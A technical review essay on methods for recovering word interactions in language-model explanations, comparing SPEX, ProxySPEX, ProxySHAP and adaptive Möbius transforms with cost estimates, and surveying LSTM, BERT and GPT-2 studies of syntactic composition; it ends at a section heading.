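A deeper problem with treating this finding as a fact about language models is that Fourier coefficients can look hierarchical even when the function isn't built up from smaller interactions. Suppose a classifier outputs 8 when "never", "fails" and "impress" are all present, and 0 otherwise. No word or pair has any effect until the remaining words are there. Yet the function has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three words, so its direct subset rate and strong hierarchy rate are both 100%.

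The conversion from Möbius coefficients to Fourier coefficients shows why:

F(T) = (−1)^|T| Σ_{S⊇T} m(S) / 2^|S|.

Every AND condition adds the same amount, up to sign, to the Fourier coefficient of every subset of its inputs. A model made of AND conditions therefore looks hierarchical in the Fourier basis regardless of how its conditions relate to one another, unless the contributions of different conditions cancel.

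Measuring the same rate among Möbius coefficients would distinguish the two possibilities. The all-or-nothing classifier's only nonzero Möbius coefficient is for the group of three, so none of that group's pairs is on the list and the rate is zero. The rate would be higher for a model in which "never fails" already has a joint effect and "impress" adds to it. Converting the surrogates that Butler and colleagues had already fitted could give these coefficients without any new model calls.

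The Möbius basis has the opposite bias. A pure parity of three words has one Fourier coefficient but eight Möbius coefficients, which form a perfect hierarchy. High rates in both bases would therefore be much better evidence than a high rate in only one. Converting Fourier coefficients to Möbius coefficients is also sensitive to missing terms. If the surrogate for the all-or-nothing classifier lacks only the Fourier coefficient of the three-word group, the single Möbius coefficient of 8 for that group disappears, and coefficients of +4 for each pair and −2 for each word appear instead. For the groups that matter most, it would be safer to test the model directly, for example by masking "impress" and checking whether "never" and "fails" still interact.

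Trees can still be a good choice. In the all-or-nothing example, the average output is 2 when "never" is kept and 0 when it is masked, so a greedy tree can find that split. Among the masks that keep "never", the averages are 4 with "fails" and 0 without. Among those that keep both, they are 8 with "impress" and 0 without, so each correct split makes the next one easier to find. A model that builds up its interactions also produces differences of this kind. Trees need single words to shift the average output, and the Fourier coefficients of single words measure those shifts. The direct subset rate is therefore a reasonable check on whether trees will work, but a poor one on how a model composes phrases.

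Even a perfect rate doesn't guarantee success. For an AND condition on ten words, the averages on the two sides of the first split differ by only 1/512 of the condition's weight, and random variation in the other words can easily hide a difference that small.

### When no single word gives a clue

Butler and colleagues built an artificial function to show where trees fail, and confirmed that boosted trees do badly on it. The function is a sum of ten parity conditions, each on five randomly chosen words, with random weights between −1 and 1 and no smaller interactions. For each condition, the average output is the same whether a given word is kept or masked, even after splitting on up to three of the condition's other words. Only the fifth split would reduce the error, so the tree would have to choose the first four by chance. SPEX should recover this function easily, because it has just ten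 nonzero coefficients and no small ones to obscure the signs.

A second artificial function used the same kind of groups but gave each subset its own random weight. Boosted trees did much better on it than LASSO, a small neural network or a random forest. The random forest's result shows that boosting is important, because a random forest averages trees that are each fitted to the whole function, whereas each boosted tree is fitted to what the earlier trees missed. The methods ranked similarly on real film reviews.

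Parities of five words may be rare in language, but double negation can come close to a smaller version of the problem. Suppose "merit" adds 1 to the output, and "not" and "without" each exactly reverse its effect. "Merit" then gives +1 alone, −1 with one negation and +1 with both. Averaged over random masks, none of the three words has any effect, so no first split on them reduces a greedy tree's error. Real classifiers are unlikely to reverse an effect so exactly. If "not" also lowers the output slightly by itself, the tree can start by splitting on it. But the example suggests that ProxySPEX is weakest where the effects of negations cancel out.

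Running ProxySPEX on a model and citing the result as evidence of hierarchy would also be circular. Each leaf contributes equally to every subset of the words on its path, so the extracted list tends to be hierarchical whatever the model does. The conference poster by Butler and colleagues includes a diagram of hierarchical interactions extracted from trees in this way, so the diagram illustrates the method but adds nothing to the evidence from SPEX.

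### Accuracy against LASSO and SPEX

The main experiments used 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, and 50 captioned images. Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX had a higher R² than LASSO even with few masks, and that the difference grew with more masks. On average, its surrogates were about 15% to 25% more faithful. LASSO levels off because a sum of word effects can't improve once the word effects are accurate, so ProxySPEX's continued improvement is good evidence that it finds real interactions. Given the same masks, SPEX caught up with LASSO only near the largest number of masks tested.

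The preprint's main text says the HotpotQA results came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the DROP results from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the appendix names the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both. The main text and appendix also differ on whether the value function was the perplexity of the original answer or its logarithm, and this choice can change which words interact. The comparison between methods probably holds either way, but it is unclear which model and which quantity the explanations describe.

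For the removal test, LASSO picks the words with the largest weights. With interactions, the best five words to remove may not be the five that matter most separately, and a 300-word review has about 20 billion sets of five. ProxySPEX turns the problem into an integer program by converting the surrogate into AND conditions and giving each condition a variable that is 1 only if all its words are kept. It then uses a standard solver to find the best set, which is feasible because the list of coefficients is short.

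The words ProxySPEX chose had more influence than those LASSO chose on all four datasets. The preprint's abstract reports an advantage of over 20%. The conference abstract by Butler and colleagues omits this figure and presents ProxySPEX as a scalable way to approximate the Shapley values of the most influential features. The poster supports that use with a test in which ProxySPEX recovered more of the top ten Shapley values from very few masks (at most n·log₂ n) than KernelSHAP, the standard regression method for SHAP.

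The same procedure can treat attention heads or training images as the features. However, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a model's "math heads" about as well as ProxySPEX did, using only the heads' separate effects. The ProxySPEX run in that comparison used a tenth of its usual number of evaluations.

### Reading an index directly from the leaves

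ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also fits boosted trees to masked outputs, but to estimate interaction indices rather than to produce a short surrogate. Thies and colleagues see two weaknesses in ProxySPEX. The number of Fourier coefficients can grow as 4^d, so ProxySPEX has to discard many of them before converting the rest into an index. Even if it kept them all, it would return the trees' interactions, which are not quite the model's.

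Their solution to the first problem skips the Fourier coefficients. Each leaf is a simple condition: certain words must be kept, certain others must be masked, and the prediction is then c. The contribution of such a condition to an interaction index has a closed formula. For the Banzhaf interaction index of a group of s words, a leaf with p words on its path contributes

(−1)^u · c / 2^(p−s),

where u is the number of words in the group that the leaf requires to be masked. A leaf contributes nothing unless every word in the group is on its path. These are the contributions in the two-split tree:

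| Leaf | Value c | Index of "never" | Index of "never fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" masked | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| "never" kept, "fails" masked | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| both kept | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 3 |

The totals agree with the Fourier coefficients found earlier, since −2 × (−0.75) = 1.5 and 4 × 0.75 = 3. For the Shapley interaction index, only the weight changes. If a leaf's path requires *a* other words to be kept and *b* other words to be masked, the weight is 1 / ((*a* + *b* + 1) · C(*a*+*b*, *a*)) instead of 1 / 2^(p−s), where C(*a*+*b*, *a*) is the number of ways to choose *a* items from *a* + *b*. Similar formulas cover Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shapley and Faith-Banzhaf.

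Calculating one interaction takes a single pass over the leaves, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the trees. Limiting the calculation to small groups saves time, because a path of eight words has 28 pairs but 256 subsets. Directly extracting every nonzero interaction of every size still takes time that grows as 2^d for each leaf, where d is the number of words on its path.

### Correcting the trees' errors

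The second improvement relies on interaction indices being additive. The model's index equals the trees' index plus the index of the residual, which is the model's output minus the trees' prediction. ProxySHAP calculates the trees' index exactly and can estimate the residual's index from the masks it already has, using SHAP-IQ's weighted average of outputs.

In the two-word example, the first tree's residuals are 1 with neither word, 0 with only "never", −1 with only "fails" and 0 with both. The joint effect in these residuals is 0 − 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Adding it to the tree's 3 gives 5, the correct index for "never fails". This correction is exact because all four masks are available. With only a sample of masks, the correction removes the trees' systematic error but adds random error, so it helps only if the random error is smaller than the systematic error it removes.

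The random error can be large. The earlier variance bound for SHAP-IQ also applies to the residual, so for groups of two or more words the bound is proportional to (largest residual)² × n^(k−1) / m, where k is the number of words in the group and m is the number of masks. For single words, log n replaces n^(k−1). A good fit makes the residuals small, which is why correcting the trees works better than averaging the raw outputs. The bound strictly requires masks that were not used to fit the trees, but ProxySHAP reuses the same masks because setting some aside for the correction gave worse results.

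Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. Above that, they advise it only when m is much larger than n^(k−1), which in their experiments meant over 10,000 masks for medium-sized inputs. On 32 tabular datasets, correcting the Shapley index of pairs still helped with up to 90 features, given enough masks. For triples, the correction made the results worse above 30 features, even with many masks.

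The growth rate in the bound is only a rough guide to these limits. For the Banzhaf index, the factor is about 4^k·√n, which grows more slowly with n, but with 35,000 masks the correction for Banzhaf pairs stopped helping at around 35 features, much earlier than for Shapley pairs. One reason is that for pairs this factor is about 16√n, which is smaller than n only above 256 features. For a film review of several hundred words, the practical choice is to use the trees without the correction, so any interaction they miss stays missing.

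ProxySHAP also gives every mask size the same chance, while ProxySPEX uses mostly half-masked text. For a 300-word review, about 3% of ProxySHAP's masks hide fewer than ten words, so the trees' training data includes some nearly intact text. Interactions that depend on intact grammar are more likely to appear in those samples, though neither paper tests this.

### The benchmark and its language results

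Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets: 46 tabular, five image, two molecular and one text. They measured the squared error of the estimated indices relative to the true values, usually over 30 inputs per dataset. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error, often by orders of magnitude. The exceptions were mostly for pairs in data with around 30 features, where KernelSHAP-IQ could have lower error if it had enough masks.

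The tabular results are a favourable test for a method based on trees, because in 24 of the datasets the model under study is itself an ensemble of boosted trees. These 24 include all but one of the datasets with more than 25 features. Thies and colleagues acknowledge the possible advantage and point out that ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of models. For large inputs, though, the evidence from other kinds of models is limited to one set of molecules, some artificial functions and the CLIP experiments described below.

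To compare ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX on the same trees, Thies and colleagues used XGBoost's default settings, without the tuning that is part of ProxySPEX. They then kept the Fourier coefficients that account for 95% of the total squared size. As they raised this threshold, ProxySPEX's results moved closer to ProxySHAP's, so much of the gap comes from discarding coefficients. A surrogate can lose 5% of its variance with little effect on R², but a Shapley interaction index adds up coefficients from many larger groups, so small losses can accumulate. ProxySHAP is therefore the better choice for estimating an index, but these results don't show that it predicts masked outputs better than a tuned ProxySPEX.

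Very little of the evidence comes from language. The only text dataset is a set of IMDB film reviews classified by DistilBERT, with 14 features per input. With so few features, it is feasible to run all 16,384 masks and calculate the indices exactly, so an approximation is unnecessary. Thies and colleagues plot the errors for this dataset but do not discuss them separately.

The closest test at a realistic size used CLIP on 200 pairs of images and captions, with 10 to 30 text tokens per caption and about 60 to 72 features in total. Exact values could not be computed, so the researchers inserted and deleted features in the order each explanation ranked them and measured the effect on CLIP's output. ProxySHAP without the correction gave a better trade-off between quality and computation than either ProxySPEX or the regression method designed for this task. With the correction, ProxySHAP took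 about ten times as long and its explanations did not improve.

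## How many model calls recovery takes

A film review of 300 words has 44,850 pairs of words, about 4.5 million triples and about 20 billion groups of five. Nobody tests every group because there are too many. But the model's output on a masked review depends on many groups at once, so a method that reuses its outputs well can need far fewer model calls than there are groups. The table gives the number of calls for this review.

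| Approach | Formula | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| SPEX, b = 4 | C(p + 1)·2^b | 2,208 |
| ProxySPEX, α = 2 | α·n·log₂ n | 4,937 |
| SPEX, b = 6 | C(p + 1)·2^b | 8,832 |
| ProxySPEX, α = 8 | α·n·log₂ n | 19,749 |
| SPEX, b = 8 | C(p + 1)·2^b | 35,328 |
| Möbius coefficients up to pairs | one call per group | 45,151 |
| Archipelago, all pairs in two contexts | n² + n + 2 | 90,302 |
| Möbius coefficients up to triples | one call per group | 4.5 million |
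| Möbius coefficients up to groups of five | one call per group | 20 billion |

### What the formulas count

In the SPEX formula, C is the number of random matrices and p is the number of shifts. With three matrices and 45 shifts, SPEX runs the model on each matrix's 2^b masks once unshifted and once with each shift, for a total of 3 × 46 × 2^b model calls.

The number of shifts is the same for any text of 216 to 466 words, so a longer text within that range needs no extra calls. For b = 8, Kang and colleagues list 43,008 calls at 1,992 words, only 22% more than at 300 words. The number of calls depends much more on b, doubling each time b rises by one. A larger b also lets SPEX separate more interactions. With 100 large coefficients, the chance that a given one is alone in its bin under one matrix falls from 68% for b = 8 to 21% for b = 6 and 0.2% for b = 4. At the lowest setting of b, SPEX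 can therefore recover only a few dominant interactions.

For ProxySPEX, the user sets the number of masks through the multiplier α, and each unit of α adds 2,469 calls for this review. Butler and colleagues used an α of 0.38, far below the values in the table, when they applied the method to 50,000 training images with 300,000 masks.

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to reach the same R². No obvious pair of rows in the table shows this saving. SPEX with b = 8 makes 1.8 times as many calls as ProxySPEX with α = 8, and SPEX with b = 4 makes fewer calls than ProxySPEX with α = 2. If the tenfold ratio held exactly for a b = 8 run on this review, ProxySPEX would match its R² with about 3,500 calls, fewer than the smallest setting in the main experiments uses. The tenfold figure comes from film reviews with DistilBERT and captioned images with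 CLIP, so it may be different for a large language model.

### Computation after the last call

Kang and colleagues describe the complexity of SPEX as roughly s·d·n, for s large coefficients of order up to d. This measures the computation needed to build the masks and decode the outputs, while the number of model calls grows only as s·d·log n. For the 300-word review with b = 8, the first formula gives on the order of ten million elementary steps. A single pass of a model with eight billion parameters over 500 tokens takes roughly eight trillion arithmetic operations, so with a model of that size, decoding adds very little to the total time.

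ProxySPEX needs 90 training runs for each explained text to choose the settings for its trees, and SPEX is often faster when both methods have the same masks. Overall, ProxySPEX is about three times faster with DistilBERT and five times faster with CLIP, because it reaches the same R² with fewer model calls.

These speed-ups are less than tenfold because training the trees takes the same time however fast the model is. If ProxySPEX makes exactly a tenth of SPEX's calls, and we ignore SPEX's decoding time, a threefold speed-up means that ProxySPEX spends about 70% of its time training the trees, and a fivefold speed-up means about half. With a slower model, the speed-up should approach tenfold.

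Extracting the interactions can also be slow. In the CLIP experiments by Thies and colleagues, ProxySPEX took about ten times as long as ProxySHAP without its correction. The correction has to combine every mask with every group of interest. For 19,749 masks of the 300-word review, that is about 900 million combinations for pairs and 88 billion for triples.

The same problem limits direct regression on all small groups. Sparse regression can work with fewer masks than unknowns, so the number of model calls might be manageable. But the standard version uses a table with a row for each mask and a column for each group, and with 19,749 masks and every group of up to three words, that table has 89 billion entries. For long texts, listing the groups can become impossible while the model calls are still feasible.

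### Time and money for a large model

The next table converts the calls into tokens, money and waiting time for a large model behind a commercial API. I assume 500 tokens per call, about 400 for the review and the rest for a question and a stored answer. Each masked word is replaced by a placeholder, so masking does not shorten the prompt. Prices differ widely between models, so I use a round $1 per million tokens. At $10 per million, the dollar figures would be ten times higher. I also assume that each call takes one second and that 50 calls run at once.

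| Approach | Tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEX, b = 4 | 1.1 million | $1.10 | 44 seconds |
| ProxySPEX, α = 2 | 2.5 million | $2.50 | 1.6 minutes |
| ProxySPEX, α = 8 | 9.9 million | $9.90 | 7 minutes |
| SPEX, b = 8 | 17.7 million | $18 | 12 minutes |
| All groups up to triples | 2.3 billion | $2,300 | 25 hours |
| All groups up to five words | 10 trillion | $10 million | 13 years |

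Explaining one review is cheap, but explaining a thousand would cost about $2,500 with the smaller ProxySPEX setting and $18,000 with the largest SPEX setting.

In Butler and colleagues' experiment on attention heads, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, running locally on one H100 graphics processor, answered 120 exam questions in about 1.7 seconds, or about 70 per second. If a masked review takes as long as one of those questions, the b = 8 run would take about eight minutes and the α = 2 run a little over one minute.

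Longer texts cost more because they need more calls and each call has more tokens. A 3,000-word text with α = 2 needs about 69,000 calls of roughly 4,100 tokens each, which cost $284, or 115 times as much as for 300 words. SPEX with b = 8 would cost only about 11 times as much as for 300 words, since the number of calls barely increases with length. But fixing b also fixes the number of bins, and a longer text may well have more interactions to separate.

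### Why n log n is a rule of thumb

The formula for ProxySPEX draws on compressed sensing, a theory of how to recover a signal from few measurements when most of its components are zero. If s of N components are nonzero, the number of suitable random measurements needed grows roughly as s·log N.

The logarithm comes from the number of bits needed to identify the groups. Picking out 100 groups from 20 billion candidates takes about 2,900 yes-or-no answers, or 29 per group, and doubling the number of candidates adds only one answer per group. For groups of up to d words, the number of candidates N is at most about n^d, so log N is about d·log n and the number of measurements grows as s·d·log n. Butler and colleagues assume that s grows in proportion to n, which gives n·log n, with the order d and the ratio s/n included in the multiplier α.

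They call this a heuristic and say that the bounds do not directly apply. One reason is that nobody has established that s grows with n. SPEX found fewer coefficients in longer reviews, although it may have missed more of them. The theory also assumes a suitable recovery procedure, such as sparse regression over all N candidates. Greedy trees have no such guarantee and can fail on a sparse function in which no single word has an average effect.

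The search for "math heads" in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* shows how much the number of evaluations depends on s. It covered all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B with 300 evaluations, while the n·log₂ n rule with α = 1 would give 10,240. The search needed so few because it looked only for a small number of separate effects. The ProxySPEX run in that comparison used 500 evaluations for just 96 heads.

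### Random masks and AND conditions

Compressed sensing needs measurements that distinguish the components from one another. Parity conditions meet this requirement because any two of them are uncorrelated over random masks that keep half the words. AND conditions don't, because they are correlated, especially when one group of words contains another. For example, most masks keep either both "never fails" and "never fails impress" intact or neither.

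Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, show that changing the share of kept words does not solve the problem. If a mask keeps each word with probability p, their measure of overlap between a group of four words and the same group plus a fifth is √p, which is 0.71 when p is one half. Reducing it to 0.4 requires p = 0.16. But a mask distinguishes the two groups only if it keeps the four words and hides the fifth, which happens about once in 1,800 masks at p = 0.16. For groups of nine and ten words, the rate is about once in 17 million.

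Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) had already tried to recover AND conditions with specially designed masks in *Learning to Understand*. Their sparse Möbius transform sorts the coefficients into bins, much as SPEX does, and chooses all its masks in advance. It needs on the order of K·t·log n calls to recover K nonzero coefficients of order up to t. They proved that a version of the method tolerates noise, but Kang and colleagues write in the SPEX paper that the method fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise.

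Möbius bin totals amplify noise, as single Möbius coefficients do. With b = 8 and an independent error of size 1 in each output, a Möbius bin total can have a typical error of 16, compared with 1/16 for a Fourier bin. In a language model, small interactions outside the short list act as this kind of noise.

The 2024 proof does not include this amplification because it adds noise of equal strength to the bin totals, not to the model's outputs. It also assumes that the nonzero coefficients are at random, unrelated positions, which is also doubtful because interactions in text often share words. In one simulation with 500 features, the noise-tolerant version used 1,000 test patterns per matrix, whereas hiding each feature in turn would have needed only 500.

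### Choosing each mask from the last answer

SPEX and ProxySPEX choose all their masks before the first model call. An adaptive method uses earlier outputs to decide what to mask next. Erginbas and colleagues use an adaptive method to avoid random masks altogether.

If the only nonzero Möbius coefficients for "Her acting never fails to impress" are +5 for "never fails" and +1 for "impress", the model outputs their sum, 6, for the full sentence. Masking some words removes the coefficient of every group containing any of them. One call on the masked sentence therefore gives the sum of the remaining coefficients, and subtracting it from 6 gives the sum of the removed ones.

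| Words masked | Output | Total for groups that use a masked word |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | – |
| Her, acting, never | 1 | 5 |
| Her, acting | 6 | 0 |
| fails | 1 | 5 |
| to, impress | 5 | 1 |

The second row is one step of bin splitting. The third row shows that no group contains "Her" or "acting", so the search can drop both words, and the 5 must come from groups that contain "never". Once the search has found that "impress" alone adds 1, it subtracts that value from later outputs. The fourth row then leaves 0, so the group with "never" also contains "fails". In the last row the 5 remains, so the group contains no other words.

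At each level of the search, at most s bins have a nonzero total, and each needs one call. Finding the members of a group takes on the order of d·log(n/d) levels, so the fully adaptive algorithm needs O(s·d·log(n/d)) calls. For the 300-word review with 100 coefficients of up to five words, this is about 3,000 calls, ignoring the constant factor.

Erginbas and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can use far fewer calls in the worst case. Describing such a list of coefficients takes at least s·d·log₂(n/d) bits, again about 3,000. If the coefficients are whole numbers from 1 to s, every output is a whole number no larger than s², so one call provides at most about 14 bits here. A deterministic algorithm therefore needs at least 207 calls in the worst case. In general, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about log s.

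An algorithm that makes fewer calls can still take longer if it can't run them in parallel. The fully adaptive algorithm makes its calls one after another, so 3,000 calls at one second each take 50 minutes. SPEX makes 35,328 calls but takes only 12 minutes when it runs 50 at once. As a compromise, the partially adaptive version makes O(s·d²·log n) calls, about 21,000 here, in about 200 rounds, and can run all the calls in a round at the same time.

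The guarantees require exact outputs and coefficients that are exactly zero outside the short list. Zhang and colleagues examined 20 inputs for each pairing of language model and dataset and found that most interactions were close to zero, but not exactly zero. With such interactions, no bin would total exactly zero, so the search would need a threshold, and one early mistake could discard a whole branch. Erginbas and colleagues leave noise as an open problem.

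They also assume that nonzero coefficients never cancel within a bin. In the three-word example from the first section, "never" had a coefficient of −1 and "impress" had +1. A bin containing only those two would total zero, and the algorithm would drop both. Exact cancellation is unlikely with real outputs, but near-cancellation has the same result if the algorithm uses a threshold.

The tests used hypergraphs, which are networks in which one edge can join many points, rather than language models. The data came from digital circuits, with up to 3,719 points, and from chemical reactions in cells, with up to 1,877. Every edge had a weight of one, so edges could not cancel each other out and the outputs were exact counts.

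I still think the approach is worth adapting to text. It starts from the intact input, so its first output already includes the effect of a ten-word AND condition that random masks would almost never satisfy. If there were no other coefficients, finding the condition's ten words among 300 would take about 50 calls, again ignoring constants.

### Fewer and larger features

The simplest way to reduce the number of calls is to use larger features, such as sentences. If the 300-word review has 15 sentences, there are 32,768 possible masks, fewer than SPEX uses on the words with b = 8. An experimenter can run them all and calculate every interaction between sentences exactly. ProxySPEX with α = 8 would need 469 calls. However, masking whole sentences can't reveal the interaction between "never" and "fails", because both words are in the same sentence.

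Coarse-to-fine methods such as *TextGenSHAP* and MExGen, the framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, recover some of that detail by splitting only the most important parts of the text into smaller units. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, applies MExGen to three models of seven to eight billion parameters and splits only the top-scoring sentence of a passage into words. But these methods score each unit separately and, as Kang and colleagues point out, do not explicitly compute interactions.

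One could combine the two ideas by making a first pass over 15 sentences, then a second pass that splits the most important sentence into its 20 words and keeps the other 14 sentences whole. The second pass would have 34 features and need about 1,400 calls with α = 8. Both passes together would take less than a tenth of the 19,749 calls needed for all 300 words.

This would find interactions within the chosen sentence, and between its words and other whole sentences. It would miss an interaction between two single words in different sentences. Choosing the sentence by its individual score is also risky, because a sentence's effect can come mainly from its interaction with another sentence. Splitting the sentences with the strongest interactions in the first pass would be safer.

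### The largest models so far

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, one of the 50 models that Qin and colleagues tested in 2026, appears to be the largest language model of known size with published interactions. The work on meta-attributions used one of the newest, Google's Gemma 3, which was released in 2025. Both studies used short prompts.

Methods that scale to hundreds of features have been tested on smaller models. The language models in the SPEX and ProxySPEX text experiments have at most eight billion parameters. Kang and colleagues also ran SPEX on GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from 2024 whose size OpenAI has not published, but the prompt was a 47-word puzzle. With b = 8, SPEX needs 27,648 calls for a text of that length.

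All of these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. At the prices assumed above, cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a single text. Access to log-probabilities may be a bigger one, since the usual value function requires the log-probability of a stored answer, which a commercial interface may not report. The GPT-4o mini experiment avoided this by using a true-or-false question, which requires the log-probabilities of only two possible next tokens.

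## What recovered interactions show about how models compose sentences

Murdoch and colleagues' negation test showed that an LSTM's interaction scores can distinguish "isn't a bad film" from "isn't very interesting". Later studies used similar scores to examine what a verb's form depends on, how a model learns long phrases, and whether its interactions follow grammar. Nearly all of this evidence comes from LSTMs, BERT and GPT-2, which are old and small by the standards of 2026.

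These findings often have simpler explanations than grammar. Grammatically linked words also tend to be close together and to occur together often. When a method masks a word, the model may be reacting to the placeholder rather than to the word's absence.

### Singular verbs and "he" as defaults

After "The boys near the car", a language model should give "greet" a higher probability than "greets". Jumelet and colleagues used their generalised contextual decomposition to trace this preference in a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia text. Their method attributes a phrase's content to that phrase even when other words control the gate.

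Researchers can also use the method with no words in the phrase. The phrase's share then starts from the network's initial state and its biases, which are learned constants. The sentence's words can only scale this share through the gates, so any remaining preference for one verb form comes mainly from the network's weights.

The table shows how often each score favours the correct verb in sentences like the one above.

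| Subject / second noun | Full model | Subject's share | Biases' share | Subject's share without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular / singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| singular / plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| plural / singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| plural / plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

A plural subject is enough to produce a plural verb. The biases favour the singular in at least 93% of the sentences in every row, whatever the subject. A singular subject provides much weaker evidence, and without the biases its contribution often favours the wrong verb. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network treats the singular as a default and needs explicit evidence to predict a plural.

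The strength of this default depends on the decomposition rules. If the bias comes first in every ordering, as in the original method, the last column falls to about 15% and 14% for singular subjects, but the asymmetry keeps the same direction. The asymmetry is also weaker in simple sentences without a second noun, where the biases favour the singular for only 67% of plural subjects.

Distance can't explain the asymmetry, because the singular and plural sentences follow the same template. Masking can't either, because the method doesn't mask any words. It seems that word frequency should produce the opposite asymmetry, since the plural verbs in the test occurred over five times as often in the training text as the singular ones. But English plural verbs look the same as infinitives ("they greet", "to greet"), so a count of word forms doesn't show how often the network saw a plural subject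 with its verb. Singular subjects could still have been more common.

For gender, frequency is a more likely explanation. Jumelet and colleagues compared the scores for "he" and "she" in sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she". The biases' share favoured "he" in every sentence. The training text contained "he" nearly four times as often as "she". The final layer adds a constant of 7.75 to the logit for "he" and 6.09 to the logit for "she", which alone multiplies the odds of "he" relative to "she" by about five. Without these constants, the biases' share still favoured "he" in more than 90% of sentences, so the gates also favour it.

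The full model could overcome this default when the nouns were clearly female. It preferred "he" in only 1.2% of sentences with two female nouns, but in 84.6% of sentences with two stereotypically female job titles and 100% of those with two stereotypically male titles. The network had therefore learned to associate some jobs with men, but job titles associated with women were usually not enough to change the default.

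*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examines which units inside large language models are active during agreement, so it doesn't test whether the singular is still a default.

### Learning long-range rules from familiar phrases

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used contextual decomposition to measure how strongly two words or phrases depend on each other. Their measure, decompositional interdependence, is

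DI(A,B) = ‖h_{A∪B} − (h_A + h_B)‖ / ‖h_{A∪B}‖.

Here h_A is the part of the hidden state that the decomposition assigns to A, and the double bars denote vector length. The measure is zero if the pair's share equals the sum of the two separate shares. It has no sign, so it does not distinguish reinforcement from redundancy, but it also works for non-adjacent words.

They first applied it to a one-layer LSTM language model and English sentences with known parse trees. A dependency tree links each word to the word it modifies, and the syntactic distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions" and two from "asked".

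Interdependence fell as words got further apart in the sentence. Among pairs equally far apart, it also broadly fell as syntactic distance increased. This held for both open word classes, such as nouns, and closed ones, such as prepositions. Raw word frequency had no clear relationship with interdependence. But these checks don't rule out phrase frequency as an explanation. "Trick questions" is both a grammatical unit and a common phrase, and Saphra and Lopez say that phrase frequency and predictability strongly influence the measure.

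Their second experiment examined how such interdependence develops during training. They generated a corpus of a million tokens at random from 1,000 symbols, and added 1,000 examples of a long-range rule. Each example was a phrase of random symbols between an opening and a closing symbol, which worked like "either" and "or" in "Either Socrates is mortal or not". The phrases came from a list of 100, so each appeared in ten examples. In one version of the corpus, the phrases appeared only in these examples. In the other, each phrase also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere, so that the network could memorise it.

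The network trained with familiar phrases learned to predict the closing symbol faster, but only when the test used those same phrases. It never learned to predict the symbol well when new phrases came between the opening and closing symbols. The network trained without familiar phrases relied mainly on the opening symbol, so it could apply the rule to new phrases.

The decomposition showed that the first network had still learned something about the rule. Even with new phrases, the opening symbol's own contribution to the prediction favored the closing symbol, and did so earlier in training than in the second network. But the first network's full prediction also depended on the interaction between the opening symbol and the phrase, which was much stronger than in the second network and grew throughout training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs learn from the bottom up, using familiar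 short phrases as scaffolding for longer patterns.

The faster learning has another possible explanation. A network makes few errors on a phrase it has memorised, so during training the error at the closing symbol passes back through the phrase with less interference from other errors. Saphra and Lopez confirmed that the training signals differ in this way, so they base their conclusion on the interdependence measurements.

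These measurements also leave some doubt about the cause of the effect. For phrases of eight symbols, the extra copies amount to 800,000 tokens, compared with a corpus of a million, so the two networks learned from text that differed greatly in overall predictability. A memorised phrase might also interact strongly with any symbol in front of it. Measuring the phrase's interdependence with an unrelated symbol would help show whether the effect is specific to the rule. Distance is not the cause, because the opening and closing symbols were equally far apart in both corpora.

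### Syntactic closeness in BERT and GPT-2

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) extended the question to transformers in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*. The work later appeared at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics as *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*. The results below come from the 2024 version, which compares GPT-2, an autoregressive model that predicts each token from the ones before it, with BERT, a masked language model that predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

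For each pair of tokens, they replaced one or both with the padding token and calculated

‖f(all) − f(without i) − f(without j) + f(without both)‖ / ‖f(all)‖,

where f is the model's list of probabilities for every word in its vocabulary. They call this the Shapley–Taylor index, but the formula uses only one context, with all other tokens present. It therefore describes the nearly intact sentence, unlike an average over random masks, and it could miss interactions that appear only when some of the other words are absent.

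In both models, interactions weakened steadily as the two tokens got further apart and as the pair got further from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the models treat distant context more like a bag of words, an unordered collection with separate effects. This doesn't quite follow from the measurement, because the formula divides by the size of the whole output, not by the effect of the two tokens. If a distant pair has little effect of any kind, its interaction will be small even if most of that effect is joint. Saphra and Lopez's measure avoids this problem by dividing by the pair's own share.

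To test for an effect of syntax, Singhvi and colleagues sorted the pairs by both kinds of distance and correlated interaction strength with syntactic distance within each category. Every statistically significant correlation was negative, so syntactically closer tokens interacted more. Across many categories, chance alone would produce significant correlations in both directions. The correlations were stronger in BERT than in GPT-2, especially for tokens far apart in the sentence.

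Controlling for distance makes this better evidence of a link with syntax than a simple average. Word frequency could still explain the result, since a verb and its object also tend to form common combinations. The size of the tokens' separate effects could too, for the same reason as distance. If BERT and GPT-2 react differently to padding tokens in the middle of a sentence, part of the difference between the models could come from the masking.

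### How much depends on the placeholder

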